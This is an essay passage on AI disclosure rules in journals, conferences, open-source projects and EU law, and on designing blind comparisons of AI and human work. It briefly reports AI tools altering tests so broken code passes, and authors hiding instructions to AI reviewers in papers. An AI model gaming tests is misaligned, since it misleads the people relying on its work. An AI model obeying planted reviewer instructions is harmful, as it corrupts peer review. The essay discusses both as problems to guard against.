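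Disclosing AI use only to the organisers avoids some of these problems. Before the jurors vote, a games festival that bans generative AI could ask every studio whether it used any and exclude those that did. A conference could send papers with agent-run experiments to someone who reruns the code. The authors might have to wait longer for a decision, but a sound paper would pass the check instead of losing marks for a fault nobody had found. Leysen and colleagues similarly suggest that conferences with AI reviewers could collect statements about AI use without showing them to the reviewer.

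Checking the work directly is the best protection where it's possible. Reviewers can run tests on code, other scientists can repeat an experiment, and a computer can check a formal proof. These checks don't show whether a correct result was worth having. Some AI tools have also altered tests to make broken code pass, so reviewers need tests that the contributor can't change.

A journal could combine all four. It could run the authors' code, have reviewers score the paper without seeing the statement about AI, have an editor read the statement, and publish the statement with the accepted paper. Readers would then know how the authors used AI, and the statement couldn't have affected the reviewers' scores. This would take more staff time, and some readers might still think less of the authors.

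### Why authors keep quiet

If honesty lowers ratings, authors have a reason to understate what AI did. An author who cared only about her own reputation would disclose AI use when

d < p × e

Schilke and Reimann found that an author who used AI loses more trust if someone exposes her than if she admits it. But even if exposure does three times as much damage, she does better on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. Many authors will be honest anyway, and they face a penalty that less honest colleagues avoid.

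He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had rules on AI, nearly all of which required disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, disclosed in the methods or acknowledgements that AI had helped with the writing.

The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimate that AI use that quarter was roughly 40 times as common as disclosure, which implies that about 17% of papers used AI. The absence of a disclosure therefore lowers the chance that a paper used AI only from about 17.2% to 16.8%. A reviewer who marked down every disclosed use would penalize about one in 40 papers that used AI.

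These authors weren't necessarily hiding anything. He and Bu suggest that some didn't know the rules or weren't sure which uses counted, while others feared a worse reception. The statistical method estimates AI use across a large group of papers and can't identify individual ones. It may count formulaic technical prose as AI writing, and it can't distinguish a grammar check from a paper written by AI.

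Journals' AI policies seem to have had little effect so far. Signs of AI use grew about as fast in journals with policies as in those without. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly the share of journals that had one. But some policies were very new, and papers take months to publish.

Journals could try to catch more undisclosed AI use, but detection software and human readers both wrongly flag some honest writers. It's safer to reduce the penalty for admitting AI use, for example by hiding the disclosure from the reviewers who score the paper.

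### ICLR's mandatory section

Another option is to ask every author directly about AI use. ICLR already required authors to disclose it in 2026, and 64% of that year's submissions included a statement, according to a count by Mohapatra and Pruthi that Leysen and colleagues cite. For 2027 the conference made the disclosure section compulsory, and in the 160 statements that Leysen and colleagues read, no authors denied using AI. Machine-learning researchers probably use AI more than most scientists, so journals might not get the same result. Still, authors are much less likely to overlook a section they have to fill in than a rule on a website.

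ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose LLM use for some tasks, including proposing hypotheses, helping with proofs, implementing methods, translating and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for others, including drafting parts of the paper and creating or editing software code. But "implement methods" often means writing code, so an author whose AI system wrote the experimental code could reasonably be unsure whether disclosure was compulsory.

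In the sample statement, authors also describe how they checked the AI's work, for example by having two of them test the code. This is more useful to a reviewer than the name of a chatbot, because she learns what someone has already verified. Authors are still responsible for everything in the paper, and the conference can reject it without review if it contains a serious falsehood from an AI model.

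Reviewers have to be open about using AI too. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who uses AI to write or edit a review must also submit her own original assessment.

ICLR prints the AI section in the paper, where reviewers can read it, but also collects some of the same information on the submission form. It could therefore show this information only to the organisers without asking authors anything new. Nobody has yet tested whether that would make human reviewers' scores fairer.

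### Rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects have tried a wider range of rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for AI policies in the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing website GitHub and found them in 245. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and classified all 281:

| Rule | Share of policies |
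|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI help with code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI help with code | 14.9% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Says that disclosure isn't required | 4.6% |
| Requires a person to be closely involved, for example by understanding and testing the code | 67.3% |
| Holds the human contributor responsible | 43.4% |

Most of these projects will therefore take AI-assisted code if a person has done some work on it. There's no sign that they are becoming stricter overall. A few months earlier, Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI help. The two samples differ, so the increase in that share since then may not be real. About seven in eight of the 2,000 popular projects had no AI policy that researchers could find.

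*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) helps explain these rules by examining policies and discussions from 67 prominent projects. Many maintainers complained that AI made contributions easy to produce but no easier to review. Others wanted someone to take responsibility for the code. CloudNativePG, which makes database software, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer.

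Some projects worry about copyright. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, rejects AI-generated code because the legal status of AI output is unsettled. That objection would apply even to flawless code, so a ban on AI code doesn't always mean that maintainers think the code is bad.

Of the 67 projects, 40 accepted AI contributions under special conditions, 14 mainly excluded them, and 13 applied the same standards whatever tools the contributor had used. Those 13 come closest to judging the code alone. They include curl, even though AI-written reports had overwhelmed its bug bounty. Yang and colleagues found many of the projects by following links from one policy to another, so the counts don't show how common each approach is.

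Projects are stricter about AI-written conversation than about AI-written code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% banned AI from comments and discussions, and 13.9% permitted it. This is probably because maintainers use conversation to find out whether a contributor understands the code, and they can't learn that from a chatbot's answers.

The best of these rules make contributors do some of the checking. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires them to paste in the results of tests they have run. Vitest, a testing tool, labels submissions that seem fully automated and closes them after three days unless a real person replies, which a wrongly suspected contributor can do in a minute.

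Other rules are riskier for honest contributors. Of the 188 countermeasures against slop that Hora and colleagues counted, 91 involved closing contributions with little or no review, and 39 involved banning or blocking users. The Deno project, which makes software for running JavaScript programs, promises not to penalize AI use but rejects code if it suspects undisclosed use. This encourages people who used AI to say so, but someone who didn't use it has nothing to disclose and no easy way to prove it. Nobody has measured how many good contributors such rules drive away.

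### Public labels in the European Union

A conference or software project can explain its rules to everyone who takes part, but a public label has to be clear to people who have never seen the rules. The European Union's AI Act has two main labelling rules. Companies that provide generative AI systems must add marks to the output that software can read, so that people can detect it. Organisations must tell the public when they use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) or to write published text that informs people about matters of public interest.

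The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that both duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that nobody has to label content published before August.

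The exceptions are large. An AI-written news article needs no public label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This is close to the open-source rule that a human must take responsibility for the code. Deepfakes in obviously artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that source code, translations and short outputs don't need machine-readable marks. So people can't assume that a human made unlabelled work, and a label doesn't show whether the work is good.

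In June the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to label AI content. An early draft required publishers to classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final version dropped that requirement but includes optional icons for fully AI-generated and AI-modified content, as well as a basic icon, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). In user tests, people found icons with a word such as "modified" easier to notice and understand. The results Freshfields describes don't show whether the icons helped people judge the content more accurately.

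### Should labels say how much AI did?

Evidence on labels that say how much AI did is mixed. Altay and Gilardi found that readers of news headlines took "AI-generated" to mean that AI did everything, and a more precise label could correct that. But readers of fiction were just as harsh when AI was only a tool, and people lost some trust even in those who had used it only for proofreading.

Precise labels therefore probably help with readers who overestimate what AI did, but not with those who think any use of it is improper. Labels may also be hard to apply. Kornia asks contributors to choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated", but admits that the last two overlap and promises not to punish anyone for choosing the wrong one. Without such a promise, cautious contributors might overstate AI's role and less honest ones might understate it.

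The amount of AI help is also a poor guide to quality. A programmer may write 95% of a program herself, and the one function she leaves to AI may be the one that fails. A label showing who checked the work and how would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on it, though researchers still need to test whether people would interpret the label as a guide to reliability.

### Designing a fair comparison

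Labels can't settle whether AI work is as good as human work. For that, someone has to compare the two under the same conditions. Suppose a magazine wants to know whether an AI system can write explanatory articles as well as its freelancers can. It could proceed as follows:

1. The editors choose 20 topics and give the same brief for each to a freelancer and the AI system, with the same length limit, source material and chance to ask questions.
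2. Before anyone starts writing, they decide that each side will submit its first finished article, and they include every article, even the failures.
3. They write down the criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and originality, and how much each one counts.
4. Someone who won't be scoring removes the names and puts all the articles in the same layout.
5. Judges who know the subjects score the articles and check the facts. Only afterwards do they guess which ones AI wrote.
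6. A second group of judges, chosen at random from the same pool, scores the same articles with their true labels.

Judges should guess whether AI was used only after scoring the work, because people who are looking for signs of AI may read or listen differently. The music listeners and machine-learning experts who had to guess seem to have done so. The guesses also show whether the blinding worked. If judges are right 90% of the time, they effectively saw labels, and their scores may reflect what they think of AI.

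The second group lets the magazine measure bias. Suppose that the blind judges give the freelancers an average of 7.0 out of 10 and the AI system 6.6, and that the judges who see labels give 7.1 and 6.0:

effect of labels = (7.1 − 6.0) − (7.0 − 6.6) = 0.7

The blind scores suggest that the freelancers are better by 0.4 points, and the labels widen the gap by another 0.7. Showing the labels to the original judges and inviting them to change their scores would save the magazine money, but it would probably underestimate the bias because people like to be consistent.

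The magazine should also calculate the label effect separately for each criterion, because doubts about AI could justify a lower score for accuracy but not for clarity. With only 20 topics, it could detect a large difference in quality but would probably miss a label effect as small as the 6% that Raj and colleagues found for fiction.

The judges' expertise also matters. People who rarely read poetry preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets, partly because ChatGPT's were easier to follow. That finding is useful to a magazine that wants to please casual readers, but not to one that wants to publish the best poetry.

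### How selection can decide the result

Choosing which articles to submit can matter more than any bias in the judges. Suppose AI and human articles are equally good on average and vary equally. If an AI enthusiast generates ten articles and submits the best against a single human article, AI will win about 91% of the time, because each of the 11 articles is equally likely to be the best and ten are by AI. If a critic submits the worst of the ten instead, AI will win only about 9% of the time.

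The best of k attempts beats a single attempt by an equally good rival with probability k ÷ (k + 1), so the best of three wins 75% of the time.

Several of the best-known comparisons use selected examples. Scott Alexander left out AI pictures with obvious mistakes, which suited his question about whether people can recognise good AI art but made AI look better than it usually does. Haverals and Martin compared unselected GPT-4 passages with a published classic, which favoured the human side. OpenAI published results for about 9% of the mathematics problems it had tried. Those results show what its model could sometimes do, but judging how often it succeeds also requires the results for the rest.

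Choosing the best of several attempts can be fair. Designers often generate many pictures and use one, and photographers work the same way. If the magazine wants to compare finished work as people would produce it, it can let both sides choose their best article from the same number of attempts, or give them the same budget. It should then report how many attempts each side made. If the budget covers one draft from a freelancer but 50 from an AI system, the freelancer may lose, and the magazine should describe that as an advantage in cost rather than in the quality of a typical article.

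### AI judges need the same precautions

A magazine with thousands of articles might want AI to score them. The AI judges also need to work blind, because labels influence them even more than they influence people. Leysen and colleagues cite an experiment in which labeling a text as Claude's raised its score and labeling it as Gemini's lowered it, whichever model had written it. They also cite evidence that AI reviewers can rate a paper higher when its authors are from prestigious universities, though not every study found this, and that some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. The magazine should therefore remove names, affiliations and invisible text, as well as any "written by AI" label, from everything it gives an AI judge.

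A fair comparison should also use the same judge for both sides. When nothing was said about AI help, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 150 conference papers an average score of 3.95 out of 10, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same papers 8.08. If Haiku had scored the human papers and Flash the AI ones, the AI papers would have seemed far better even if the two sets were identical. Each judge should also score everything at least twice, because the AI reviewers changed their rating of the same paper the second time in 5% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and how the researchers asked.

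Blinding can't remove an AI judge's preference for its own style. Models tend to favour their own output, possibly because it is familiar, and they may detect that familiarity without a label. The magazine could use a judge from a different company, but that model may also favour AI prose. So the magazine should have human experts score a random sample of the same articles blind. If the AI judge favours AI articles more than the experts do, the magazine shouldn't let it choose between AI and the freelancers.
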